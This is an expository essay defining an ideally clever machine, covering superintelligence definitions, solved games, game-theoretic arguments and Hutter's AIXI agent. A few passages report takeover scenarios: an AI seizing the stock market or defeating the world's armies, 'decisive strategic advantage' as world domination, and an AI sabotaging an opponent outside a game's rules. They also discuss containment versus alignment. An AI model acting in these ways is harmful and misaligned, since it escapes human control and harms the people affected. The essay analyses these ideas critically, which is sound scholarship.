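# An ideally clever machine: what it would mean, and whether it could be outsmarted or contained

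## The idea of an ideal problem-solver

An ideal problem-solver is a hypothetical agent that always chooses as well as its information, physical means and time allow. The version considered here is a machine that solves every problem cleverness can solve. It is also assumed to have a response ready for every contingency and to react without delay. Nobody has built such a machine, and there are reasons to doubt that anybody could. It is a limiting case, like the frictionless plane in mechanics. If the ideal problem-solver cannot do a task, no real machine with the same information, means and time can do it through cleverness. A real machine may still fail at many tasks that the ideal would find easy.

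No single source defines the ideal problem-solver. The first stipulation, from game theory, is that the agent has a strategy, meaning a complete plan that fixes a response to every situation that could arise. The mathematics of optimal agents adds the idea of choosing as well as possible in an unfamiliar world. Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with giving AI systems aims that people would endorse, have developed terms for degrees of ability. Much of this work builds on a definition from the 1960s.

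### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which citations date to 1965 or 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (Good, 1966). He argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He also forecast that people would more probably than not build one within the twentieth century, though they did not (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

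*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) restates Good's definition as the requirement that the machine's intelligence far surpass that of every human in every intellectual domain. This is too weak to define an ideal, because one machine that meets it may still be far cleverer than another. Taken literally, it is also impossible to meet, because humans can already perform as well as possible in some domains. A careful child can learn to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, and no intellect can far surpass that. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, avoids this problem by requiring that in every cognitive domain the machine either beat all humans by a wide margin or perform as well as possible.

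In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest", as Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) quote him in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. He distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". In *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of the book in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Christof Koch illustrates speed with a mind that reaches general relativity in an hour instead of Einstein's decade,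 collective intelligence with a team of Einsteins, and quality with the gap between Einstein and a person of very low intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, says the three forms differ in "direct reach" because they suit different tasks, but have the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually lead to the others.

All three are still comparisons with people, and none amounts to the ideal. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a passage in which Bostrom imagines a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one, which watches a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet over several hours. (A cup falling from waist height takes a little under half a second, so somewhat over an hour is more accurate.) Even that mind has a reaction time, though a very short one, whereas the ideal has none. A response can also be quick because it was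 prepared in advance. The reading-group guide gives the example of a shoplifter at Target, the American retailer, where an employee can step in at once because the company worked out its procedures months or years before. Readiness and speed of thought are different, so the ideal has a stipulation for each.

More recently, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a very high human benchmark in *From AGI to ASI*. A superintelligent system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do so perhaps ten times faster. They treat machine intelligence as a continuum and place at its far end AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that no computer could run exactly. They also warn that a machine far beyond the human level would not be omnipotent, and might still be unable to cure ageing or rearrange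 matter at will.

### What counts as cleverness

The meaning of "intelligence" is often unclear in this literature. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) objects that Bostrom never defines it in a way that anyone could quantify, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* similarly objects that his book uses three quite different conceptions of it. These objections have some force, because if intelligence means whatever enables an agent to get its way, then "a sufficiently intelligent machine could do it" is true of almost anything and therefore uninformative.

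Cleverness, in the narrower sense that the ideal requires, is whatever an agent can gain by choosing better with fixed information, physical means and time. If two agents have the same observations, tools and deadline, any difference in how well they do, apart from luck, is a difference in cleverness.

Time belongs on that list because people can mistake speed for intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes the two by imagining a virtual society that runs on ever faster computers. If everything speeds up uniformly, it is not clear that the inhabitants would notice. Outsiders would see more happen per hour, but the inhabitants would not necessarily be making better choices than before.

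A clever agent whose starting information is fixed can still investigate. Looking through a microscope or questioning a witness is an action like any other that takes time and equipment, and the agent will choose its inquiries well. But it cannot start out knowing facts it has had no evidence of.

### Solvable in fact, solvable on the evidence

Even so, the claim that a machine "solves every problem cleverness can solve" is ambiguous. Suppose the owner of a locked safe drew a four-digit code at random, memorised it and left. The lock allows three attempts and then locks permanently. Can the ideal problem-solver open the safe?

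A problem is solvable in fact if some available course of action would reach the goal, whether or not anyone could know which. Opening the safe is solvable in this sense, because the keypad works, the right code is one of 10,000, and any visitor can type it. A problem is solvable on the evidence only if the information at hand is enough to pick out a course of action that reaches the goal, or probably reaches it. Opening the safe is not solvable in this second sense, because nothing in the room indicates the right code. Any three different guesses have the same chance of including it, 3 in 10,000, so the cleverest agent conceivable does no better than a visitor who types the first three codes that come to mind.

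Small changes to the story alter this. If the lock allowed unlimited attempts at ten seconds each, anybody could try all 10,000 codes in about 28 hours and be certain to succeed. If the limit stays at three but four of the keys show wear, a visitor who overlooks the wear still has 3 chances in 10,000. One who notices it can infer that the code uses each of those digits once, which leaves 24 possible orders and raises the chance of success to one in eight. Since both visitors had the same keypad, the improvement comes entirely from cleverness. But with 24 equally likely orders and no further clue, no mind can do better than one in eight with three guesses.

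The same point in symbols: write $E$ for the evidence, $G$ for reaching the goal and $a$ for a course of action open to the agent. The ideal problem-solver picks the $a$ that maximises

$$P(G \mid E, a),$$

the probability of success given what it has to go on. (Where success comes in degrees, expected value takes the place of probability.) An agent that solved everything solvable in fact would have to do something different. For each way $w$ that the world might be, it would have to pick an action that works in $w$, without $E$ having revealed which $w$ is the actual one. With the unworn keypad, the best choice on the evidence succeeds with probability 0.0003, while an agent matching its action to the true code succeeds with probability 1. Decision theorists call the gap the value of perfect information. Learning the code would close it, and no improvement in choosing will.

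A machine that solved every problem that can in fact be solved would need omniscience or unfailing luck, and neither is a kind of cleverness. A better claim to test is that an ideally clever machine solves every problem that can be solved on the available evidence, and otherwise gets the best odds of success that the evidence permits.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a problem similar to the safe, a search landscape with a single inaccessible peak surrounded by perfectly flat ground. An advanced agent might do no better than a human on it. Such cases are extreme, and they don't show that the ideal is weak. A real safe offers other ways in, such as its hinges, its manufacturer and an owner who might talk. Arbital compares superintelligence to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still far too hot for a standard flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

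### Superhuman, efficient, optimal

Ability comes in several grades below the ideal, and games provide clear examples. A system is superhuman at a task if it is reliably better than every human, though it may still have weak spots. Chess programs had reached that point by about 2006. For some years afterwards, however, a person working with a program could still improve on its play, so the programs were making errors that a human could catch.

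A system is efficient, relative to a given observer, if it makes no error which that observer could systematically predict or correct. For chess programs and human observers this came somewhere around 2016, when teams of humans and machines began to lose out to machines playing alone. In the words of Arbital, an efficient agent "never makes a mistake you can predict". It may still make mistakes. A superintelligence might misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but no human could say beforehand that its estimate would come out 10 percent too low. There is a matching test for choices. Let $U$ be whatever the agent is trying to maximise, and suppose that a human can think of a policy $\pi_1$ that does better than $\pi_0$ as far as anyone can see, so that

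$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0] < \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1].$$

Then we should not expect an efficient agent to follow $\pi_0$. It might not follow $\pi_1$ either, since there may be something even better that the human has missed.

A system is optimal if it performs as well as the task allows. A computer has been able to play checkers perfectly since 2007, and no opponent, however intelligent, can beat it.

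A program need not reach these grades in order. Perfect tic-tac-toe play is optimal but not superhuman. In a more complex game, a program may beat every master yet still make occasional mistakes that the masters can see, which makes it superhuman but not efficient. Beating every human also doesn't show how close a program is to perfect play. Some Go masters had thought they were one or two stones short of perfect play (a stone is the game's unit of head start), but after encountering DeepMind's program AlphaGo, they guessed three or four.

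The ideal problem-solver is optimal given its evidence, so it is efficient relative to anyone who knows no more than it does. But the owner of the safe knows the code, so she can see that a guess is wrong as the machine types it, and she could have bet heavily in advance that it would fail. She has this advantage because she knows one fact that the machine doesn't, and she would have it even if she reasoned poorly.

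### Outsmarting, overpowering, containing, aligning

People who ask whether humans could "beat" such a machine may mean any of four things, including outsmarting it and overpowering it. To outsmart an opponent is to win by making better choices, without superior force or position. To overpower it is to win through force, resources or a better starting point, regardless of who makes better choices. A grandmaster who starts a game without her queen may well lose to a player she would ordinarily crush, but we wouldn't say that the player outsmarted her.

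Cleverness can make up for a bad position, up to a point. Arbital gives the example of a superhuman Go player who gives the best human two stones and might win anyway. It extends this to an AI that turns $1,000 into control of the stock market within a month, or defeats the world's combined armed forces with a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start, but it offers no calculation for either case. How far these extensions hold depends on how much room for better choices each situation leaves, which can't be learned from Go. Bostrom's notion of a "decisive strategic advantage" raises the same issue. *Don't Fear the Reaper* describes this as a technological lead big enough for complete world domination, which a system will have if it is intelligent enough relative to its rivals. The claim that outsmarting rivals leads to overpowering them needs a separate argument.

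How much a superintelligence can achieve also depends on which actions are available to it. Within the rules of tic-tac-toe, it can do no better than draw against a competent human. Arbital suggests that if it badly wanted to win a real match, it might sabotage the other player, since a real match allows actions outside the rules.

Containing a system means keeping its effects on the world within limits it did not choose. Aligning it means giving it aims such that people would welcome what it does without any limits in place. A hostile machine that is securely confined is contained but unaligned, and a benevolent machine operating freely is the reverse. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention humanity need ever make, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His plan makes containment depend on alignment, because people must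 already have aligned the machine well enough to trust its advice on how to contain it. Alignment writers also call a machine "cognitively uncontainable" if humans cannot survey all the options it might consider. This term describes a limit of human imagination, so such a machine might still be contained in the first sense.

Now that the terms are defined, we can turn the doubts about an ideally clever machine into questions with at least partial answers. Does a best choice always exist, and could any machine find it immediately, in every situation? What problems would such a machine fail to solve because it lacked information? Could a weaker mind still outsmart it, check its answers, or contain it? And since real AI systems are superhuman at some tasks and clumsy at others, how much of what is true of the ideal is true of them?

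## Perfect play in games with known rules

In a finite game where two players take turns, both can see the whole position and nothing depends on luck, there is a best move at every turn. Such games are the clearest evidence that the idea of an ideal problem-solver is coherent, and people have built ideal players for a few of them.

### Strategies and backward induction

Suppose four counters lie on a table. Ann and Ben take turns removing one or two of them, starting with Ann, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

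A strategy, in the sense used by John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded modern game theory, has to provide for every situation, and Ben faces two. Ann may take one counter and leave three, or take two and leave two. He has two possible replies to each, so he has four strategies. (If he gets another turn, only one counter remains and he has no choice.) In symbols, a strategy for player $i$ is a function

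$$s_i : X_i \to A_i$$

that assigns an available move to every position in $X_i$, the set of positions where $i$ has to move. Ben could write his strategy on a card, give it to a clerk and go home. For a game as large as chess, no card would be big enough.

We can find the best strategies by working backwards from the end of the game, a method called backward induction. With one or two counters left, the player to move takes them and wins. With three left, the player to move loses, because either move leaves the opponent one or two. With four left, the player to move should therefore take one. So Ann can force a win, and all four of Ben's strategies lose to hers. An ideal problem-solver in Ben's place would also lose if Ann played correctly. If she took two counters instead, Ben could take the other two and win.

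In 1913 the German logician Ernst Zermelo proved, using chess as his example, that in any finite game of the type described above, either the first player can force a win, the second player can force a win, or each can force at least a draw. The usual proof labels every final position as a win, loss or draw and then works backwards one turn at a time. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Otherwise it is a draw if some move leads to a draw, and a loss if none does. Since the game is finite, the labels eventually reach the starting position. Chess must therefore have one of these three results under perfect play, but nobody has proved which.

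### Solved games

Researchers distinguish three levels of solving a game. An ultra-weak solution establishes the result of perfect play from the start, but may give no strategy for achieving it. One example is the proof that the first player can always win Hex, a board game that cannot end in a draw. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then adopt that strategy, since an extra stone is never a disadvantage. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy, though the proof does not provide it. A weak solution adds strategies that secure the result from the starting position, and a strong solution provides strategies for every position that could arise.

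Tic-tac-toe is small enough to solve strongly by hand. Its nine squares allow at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ arrangements, and perfect play leads to a draw.

Checkers has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that it too is a draw with perfect play. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. According to IEEE Spectrum, Schaeffer first built a database backwards from the possible endings. He took seven years to cover positions with up to eight pieces. The finished database covered positions with up to ten pieces and stored 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. A forward search from the opening then only had to reach positions in the database.

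The proof could skip most of the game's positions. To show that one side can hold a draw, it needs only one adequate move at each of that side's turns, but it must cover every move by the other side. (With the four counters, we never needed to check what happens after Ann takes two.) The resulting program, Chinook, is the perfect checkers player mentioned earlier.

Othello is much larger, with roughly $10^{28}$ positions. The preprint *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reported a weak solution, again a draw. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 positions that can arise ten moves into the game and had an existing program estimate the result of each. He then picked 2,587 whose results would settle the whole game if the estimates were right. Confirming those estimates meant solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. The search visited about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ positions, or one for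 every seven billion in the game. Takizawa acknowledges that a hardware fault could have corrupted some of the calculation, but thinks this is very unlikely to overturn the draw. He has published the code and data.

Chess was still unsolved when Takizawa wrote. He speculated that it might be next, though perhaps only after theoretical breakthroughs. But programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to build tables that give the correct result for every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A program with these tables plays such endings perfectly.

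Perfect play can reveal much that experts have missed. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows a checkers position that masters considered a certain win for White for 97 years, until Chinook refuted them in less than a second. But perfect play cannot change the value of a position. Schaeffer told the magazine that a person who played perfectly could still draw against Chinook. The ideal problem-solver would do no better against that person, and it would lose if it took over a lost position against an opponent who made no mistakes. In both cases the opponent needs only enough skill to play this one game without mistakes, and in simple games many people have it.

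### Randomness as a defence

When players choose at the same time or hide their cards, any fixed plan can be a weakness. In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal them. Let the machine win a penny if the coins match, and the human win one if they differ. If the human shows heads with probability $h$ and the machine with probability $q$, the machine's expected gain per round is

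$$(2h-1)(2q-1).$$

If the human tosses a fair coin, $h = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the first factor is zero and the machine's expected gain is zero whatever it does. Even if it knows everything about the human's past, it wins only half the rounds on average. This holds as long as the machine can't see the coin or predict how it will land.

If the human shows heads with probability $h = 0.6$, a machine that notices can always show heads and gain an average of 0.2 pennies a round, or about 200 over 1,000 rounds. A human who always shows heads loses every round. A human who strictly alternates heads and tails shows each side half the time, but also loses every round once the machine has noticed the pattern. Showing each side equally often therefore doesn't protect the human unless the choices are also unpredictable.

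Von Neumann proved in 1928 that something similar holds in every finite two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game). Each player has a strategy, possibly a randomised one, that guarantees at least a certain average result, and neither can guarantee more. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the strategy. Game theorists call a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other.

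*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) came very close to such a strategy for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ distinct decision points. The algorithm repeatedly played against itself. At each decision point it tracked the regret for each action, meaning how much more it would have won by taking that action, and shifted probability towards the actions with high regret. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores.

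Bowling and colleagues measured the strategy's exploitability, which is how far its average result against the strongest possible opponent falls below the best result any strategy can guarantee. This came to 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a forced bet that serves as the unit of stakes). They imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and never misses a chance to exploit the strategy. Luck matters so much in poker that this person would still have at least a one-in-20 chance of finishing behind. They therefore describe the game as "essentially" solved.

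Their result also shows that a perfect poker player who never dealt would expect to lose money slowly to an equally perfect opponent, because the dealer has an advantage of about 0.088 big blinds per hand.

### Playing safely and exploiting mistakes

A strategy that nobody can exploit may fail to take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. In matching pennies, a machine that wins when the coins match can toss a fair coin and break even on average against everyone, including a person who always shows heads. To win more, it has to show heads more often, which makes it predictable. If the person was setting a trap and switches to tails, a machine that always shows heads will lose every round until it adjusts.

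Poker is less extreme, because some mistakes, such as folding a hand that cannot lose, cost money against any sound opponent. Takizawa's Othello program is certain never to lose from the starting position, which is all that a weak solution requires, but he does not guarantee that it will take advantage of a blunder. A program that always chose the best move, even after the opponent's mistakes, would meet a stricter standard that Takizawa calls "semi-strong" solving.

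Even that standard takes no account of who the opponent is. In a drawn chess position, several moves may preserve the draw, but one of them may lead to positions that this opponent usually misplays. The ideal problem-solver would use the opponent's past games as evidence and choose that move. If it had no evidence of an opponent's intentions, it could play safe and accept the guaranteed result.

### Ismail's impossibility theorem

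Outside zero-sum games, both players can gain from the same outcome, and it is less clear what superhuman play would mean. The economist Mehmet Ismail raises this question in King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) and points out that most economic and social interactions are not zero-sum. He also claims to have proved that, under certain conditions, no machine could be superhuman in all such interactions.

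The first version of the argument, by Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, derived the impossibility from three conditions on the human player. The revised version, Ismail's *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022, revised 2023), counts the machine itself as a fourth assumption and argues that the four are inconsistent:

- **Superhuman machine.** The machine outperforms the human in at least one game, and the human never outperforms it in any. It must also be able to earn at least what people earn on average in each game.
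- **Access.** The human knows the machine's strategy.
- **Rationality.** The human picks whichever strategy earns her the most against it.
- **Unpredictability.** The human is free to depart from whatever the machine predicts.

One player "outperforms" another if it earns a higher expected payoff when the two play each role equally often. Ismail argues that any three of the assumptions can hold together. Without access, for example, the human would have to guess the machine's strategy and might guess wrong.

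His proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Continuing increases the combined payoff but lets the other player stop next. The payoffs for a six-turn game are as follows:

| Game stops at | Player deciding | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | First | 2 | 1 |
| Turn 2 | Second | 1 | 4 |
| Turn 3 | First | 4 | 3 |
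| Turn 4 | Second | 3 | 6 |
| Turn 5 | First | 6 | 5 |
| Turn 6 | Second | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | | 8 | 7 |

At turn 6 the second player gets 8 by stopping and 7 by continuing, so she stops. Knowing this, the first player stops at turn 5 to get 6 rather than 5. The same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so the first player stops at turn 1 and the game ends with payoffs of 2 and 1. People seldom play this way. Ismail cites Krockow and colleagues' review of centipede experiments, in which the earliest average stopping point for games with payoffs like these was 40 percent of the way through.

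A machine that followed backward induction would therefore earn less than ordinary people, so it would not count as superhuman. The same is true of a machine that stopped at turn 1 more than three-quarters of the time. In a game with $m$ turns, it could earn at most $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25(m+2) = 2 + 0.25m$, which is below the human average if the game is long enough. The machine must therefore be willing to continue. But the human has read its strategy and can stop just before it does. If the machine moves first and plans to stop at turn 5, she stops at turn 4 and wins by 6 to 3. If it moves second and plans to stop at turn 6, she stops at turn 5 and wins by 6 to 5. Ismail concludes that the human outperforms any machine that meets the other conditions.

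The proof contains a small error that is easy to fix. Ismail puts the human average above $0.8m - 0.5$. But when a game stops at turn $n$, the two players get $n + 0.5$ on average, so they get $0.4m + 0.5$ if it stops 40 percent of the way through. In a ten-turn game, that is 4.5 rather than 7.5. With this correction, the argument requires a game of more than ten turns, rather than the minimum of six that Ismail gives.

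A more serious problem arises if the machine randomises, as Ismail's definitions allow. Suppose it continues until its last turn and only then rolls a die, which makes it stop with probability 0.6. The human knows the probability but not how the die will land.

If the machine moves first, its last turn is turn 5. The human can stop at turn 4 for a certain 6. If she waits, she gets 5 with probability 0.6 and otherwise reaches turn 6, where she stops for 8. Waiting is her best reply because it averages 6.2, and the machine then averages $0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 5 = 5.6$. If the machine moves second, its last turn is turn 6. She can stop at turn 5 for 6, but continuing again averages 6.2, and the machine then averages $0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 7 = 7.6$. Over the two games the machine averages a total of 13.2 and the human 12.4, even though she has read its strategy and plays her best reply.

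Making the game longer does not help her. Let $p$ be the probability that the machine stops at its last turn. Continuing is her best reply as long as $p$ is below two-thirds, and over a pair of $m$-turn games the expected earnings are

$$\text{machine: } 2m + 2p, \qquad \text{human: } 2m + 4 - 6p.$$

The machine comes out ahead whenever $p$ is above one-half. Any probability between one-half and two-thirds is therefore enough, so this centipede game cannot establish the theorem, however long it is, though some other game might. The theorem also appears in the journal version, Ismail's *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (2024).

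The unpredictability condition is also weaker than its name suggests. A rational human who knows the machine's strategy will choose whatever is best for her, and the machine can usually work out what that is. In the example above, it can predict that she will keep going.

Even if the theorem were sound, its definition of outperforming would limit its significance. The definition compares the two players' payoffs, but a player who wants a high payoff has no reason to care who gets more. A machine that moves first and stops at once beats the human by 2 to 1. If it instead planned to stop at turn 5 and she stopped at turn 4, it would lose by 6 to 3. Earning more and beating the opponent are equivalent goals in a zero-sum game, but they can conflict in the centipede game. An ideal problem-solver whose goal was its own payoff would prefer losing with 3 to winning with 2.

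The access and rationality conditions are also hard for the human to meet, because she must find a best reply to the machine in every game. For six turns of the centipede game, that takes a few minutes with a pencil. In Othello, the best reply to a perfect program only draws. A winning reply might exist against a strong but imperfect program, but finding it could take a search on the scale of Takizawa's. The original version of the theorem also lets the human copy the program's strategy, but using its own moves against it would only bring her up to its level.

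## The best possible agent in an unknown world

Unlike checkers, most problems don't come with a full set of rules. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, once. In one possible world, the left button brings a reward every day from then on and the right button brings nothing. In another, the buttons are reversed. The agent has no way to tell beforehand which world it is in. Whichever button it presses, it would get nothing in one of the two worlds, so no agent can do well in both.

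The example comes from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, in which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2003) presents the best-known theory of an ideal agent in an unknown world. It shows that "optimal" cannot mean best in every possible world, so Hutter defines it as best on average, with some worlds counting for more than others. He calls the optimal agent AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues place it at the far end of their scale of machine intelligence.

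### Building AIXI

In each cycle $k$ of Hutter's model, an agent takes an action $a_k$, and its environment then returns an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a lifetime of $m$ cycles. Chess fits the model if a win brings a reward of 1 and everything else brings 0. An agent that knew exactly how its environment responded could examine every course of action and pick the best, much as in backward induction. Hutter remarks that such knowledge makes the problem trivial.

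He removes the assumption by treating the environment as an unknown computer program $q$ that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. AIXI starts with every possible program as a candidate and discards those whose output conflicts with what it has observed. Infinitely many always remain, so it also needs a prior, a weighting of the candidates adopted before it has any evidence. Hutter gives a program of length $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff's earlier theory of prediction.

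AIXI then picks the action that leads to the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will go on choosing well afterwards:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum runs over the programs that, given the actions $a_1,\dots,a_m$, would output exactly these observations and rewards, including those the agent has already received. The rest is backward induction again, with AIXI maximising over its own actions and taking a weighted average over the environment's responses.

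A small case shows the formula at work. A booth has two levers, and a visitor gets two pulls. Pulling the correct lever earns half a point. Suppose only three programs could be running the booth, with the following (invented) lengths:

| Program | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Left always pays | 2 bits | 1/4 |
| Right always pays | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| Left pays first, then right | 4 bits | 1/16 |

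The weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so the probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If the agent starts with the left lever, it wins the first pull with probability 5/7. After a win it should pull left again, because "left always pays" is still four times as likely as the third program. After a miss, only "right always pays" remains, so pulling right is certain to succeed. The expected total is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac67=\tfrac{11}{14}$, or about 0.79. Starting with the right lever gives only $\tfrac47$, or about 0.57, so the agent starts with the left.

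The best plan can depend on the agent's lifetime $m$, and an agent that lives for ever may have no best plan. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent that can take $l$ days of holiday after $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, where only the holidays bring reward. An agent that lives for 110 days should work for 10 and then rest for 100, and one that lives longer should work longer first. An immortal agent can always improve its plan by putting off the holiday for another day, so it works for ever and earns no reward, even though it knows the rules perfectly. The usual remedy is to discount the future, so that distant rewards count for less and the total stays finite.

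### The Legg-Hutter measure

The same weighting can grade any agent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi},$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all computable environments whose rewards add up to at most 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environments may involve chance, provided that a program can compute the probabilities.

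With only the three booths in the sum, the scores are easy to work out:

| Agent | Left pays (1/4) | Right pays (1/8) | Left, then right (1/16) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls left | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 9/32 |
| Pulls at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7/32 |
| Starts left, then learns | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 11/32 |
| Starts right, then learns | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 8/32 |
| Knows the program in advance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14/32 |

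The agent that starts left and learns has the highest score possible without inside information. An agent that already knew which world it was in would score 3/32 more, and that difference is the value of perfect information, as with the code to the safe. AIXI has the highest score over all computable environments because it is defined to maximize that score. Legg and Hutter argue that the chess computer Deep Blue would score below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

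A high score does not guarantee success. In one example, a questioner points to twenty \$10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note whenever the player answers yes. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will be answering yes every time, but the player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dimmer player who has not noticed the pattern might say no and survive, even though yes was the better choice on the evidence.

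### The cost of computing it

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case, so no computer can run AIXI and nobody can calculate an agent's exact Legg-Hutter score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test serve different purposes. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although any test can check for only some regularities.

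Hutter also constructed a computable version called AIXI*tl*. It outperforms every agent whose program is at most $l$ bits long and takes at most time $t$ per cycle, but its own computing time per cycle is on the order of $t\cdot2^{l}$. If $l$ is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, and $t$ is a millionth of a second, each cycle takes about $10^{24}$ seconds, roughly three million times the age of the universe.

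AIXI*tl* therefore exceeds the time limit that applies to the agents it is compared with. In his earlier report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter explains that he would have preferred an agent that kept to the limit and was still at least as intelligent as every other agent that did. Such an agent may not exist, so he settled for one that exceeds the limit by a constant factor of $2^{l}$.

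### No free lunch

Another objection is that no method is best once we count all problems equally. Suppose there are three closed boxes, each of which may or may not hold a coin, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. Someone opens one box and uses what she finds to choose the next. Whatever the first box held, each of the others has a coin in half of the remaining arrangements. Every way of searching therefore finds half a coin per box on average, and the most careful searcher does no better than one who opens boxes at random. David Wolpert and William Macready proved more generally in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that, averaged over all possible problems of this kind, all search methods that never look in the same place twice perform equally well.

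The theorem does not make an ideal agent impossible. In a world where every arrangement is equally likely, an ideal agent still gets the best odds the evidence permits, but so does every other agent, because past observations carry no information about what comes next. AIXI's prior gives more probability to worlds with patterns, so an agent can learn from what it observes. If, for example, "all full" and "all empty" each have probability 1/4 and the other six arrangements have 1/12 each, then finding a coin in one box raises the chance of a coin in the next from 1/2 to 2/3.

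Mathematics can't settle whether such a prior suits the actual world. Legg and Hutter defend simplicity by pointing to intelligence tests. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits these numbers and gives 58 next. This shows that people count the simple answer as the intelligent one, but it doesn't show that the world is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the measure.

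### Bad priors

Even those who accept Occam's razor have to choose a programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language. In theoretical work the choice is between universal Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. Suppose that in another language "right always pays" takes 2 bits and "left always pays" takes 3. The best agent under the resulting prior pulls right first. By the original measure it scores 8/32, less than the 9/32 of an agent that always pulls left and never learns.

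With more pulls, an agent could soon recover from a wrong first guess like this. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that other priors do permanent damage. For any computable policy (a strategy, such as always doing nothing), we can define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but never gives any reward after the first departure from it. Suppose the prior gives this environment ten times the weight of all the ordinary ones together. While the agent obeys, this environment and the ordinary ones produce the same observations, so the probability of punishment stays at 10/11. The agent can then expect at most 1/11 of the maximum reward if it departs from the policy, so it will obey as long as it expects more than that from obeying.

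Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It still gives some weight to every computable environment, so the agent is still a version of AIXI. But if the agent's task is to predict a string of binary digits, a dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only a third of them right, when tossing a coin would get half. The threat doesn't affect an agent that cares only about its next reward.

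The choice of prior affects the measure as well as the agent. AIXI with one prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a Legg-Hutter scale that uses another. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the scale uses a suitable prior.

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. Any policy and its rival act differently in some situation, and some computable environment leads to that situation, then gives reward forever after the first policy's action and none after the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it cannot dominate the first policy.

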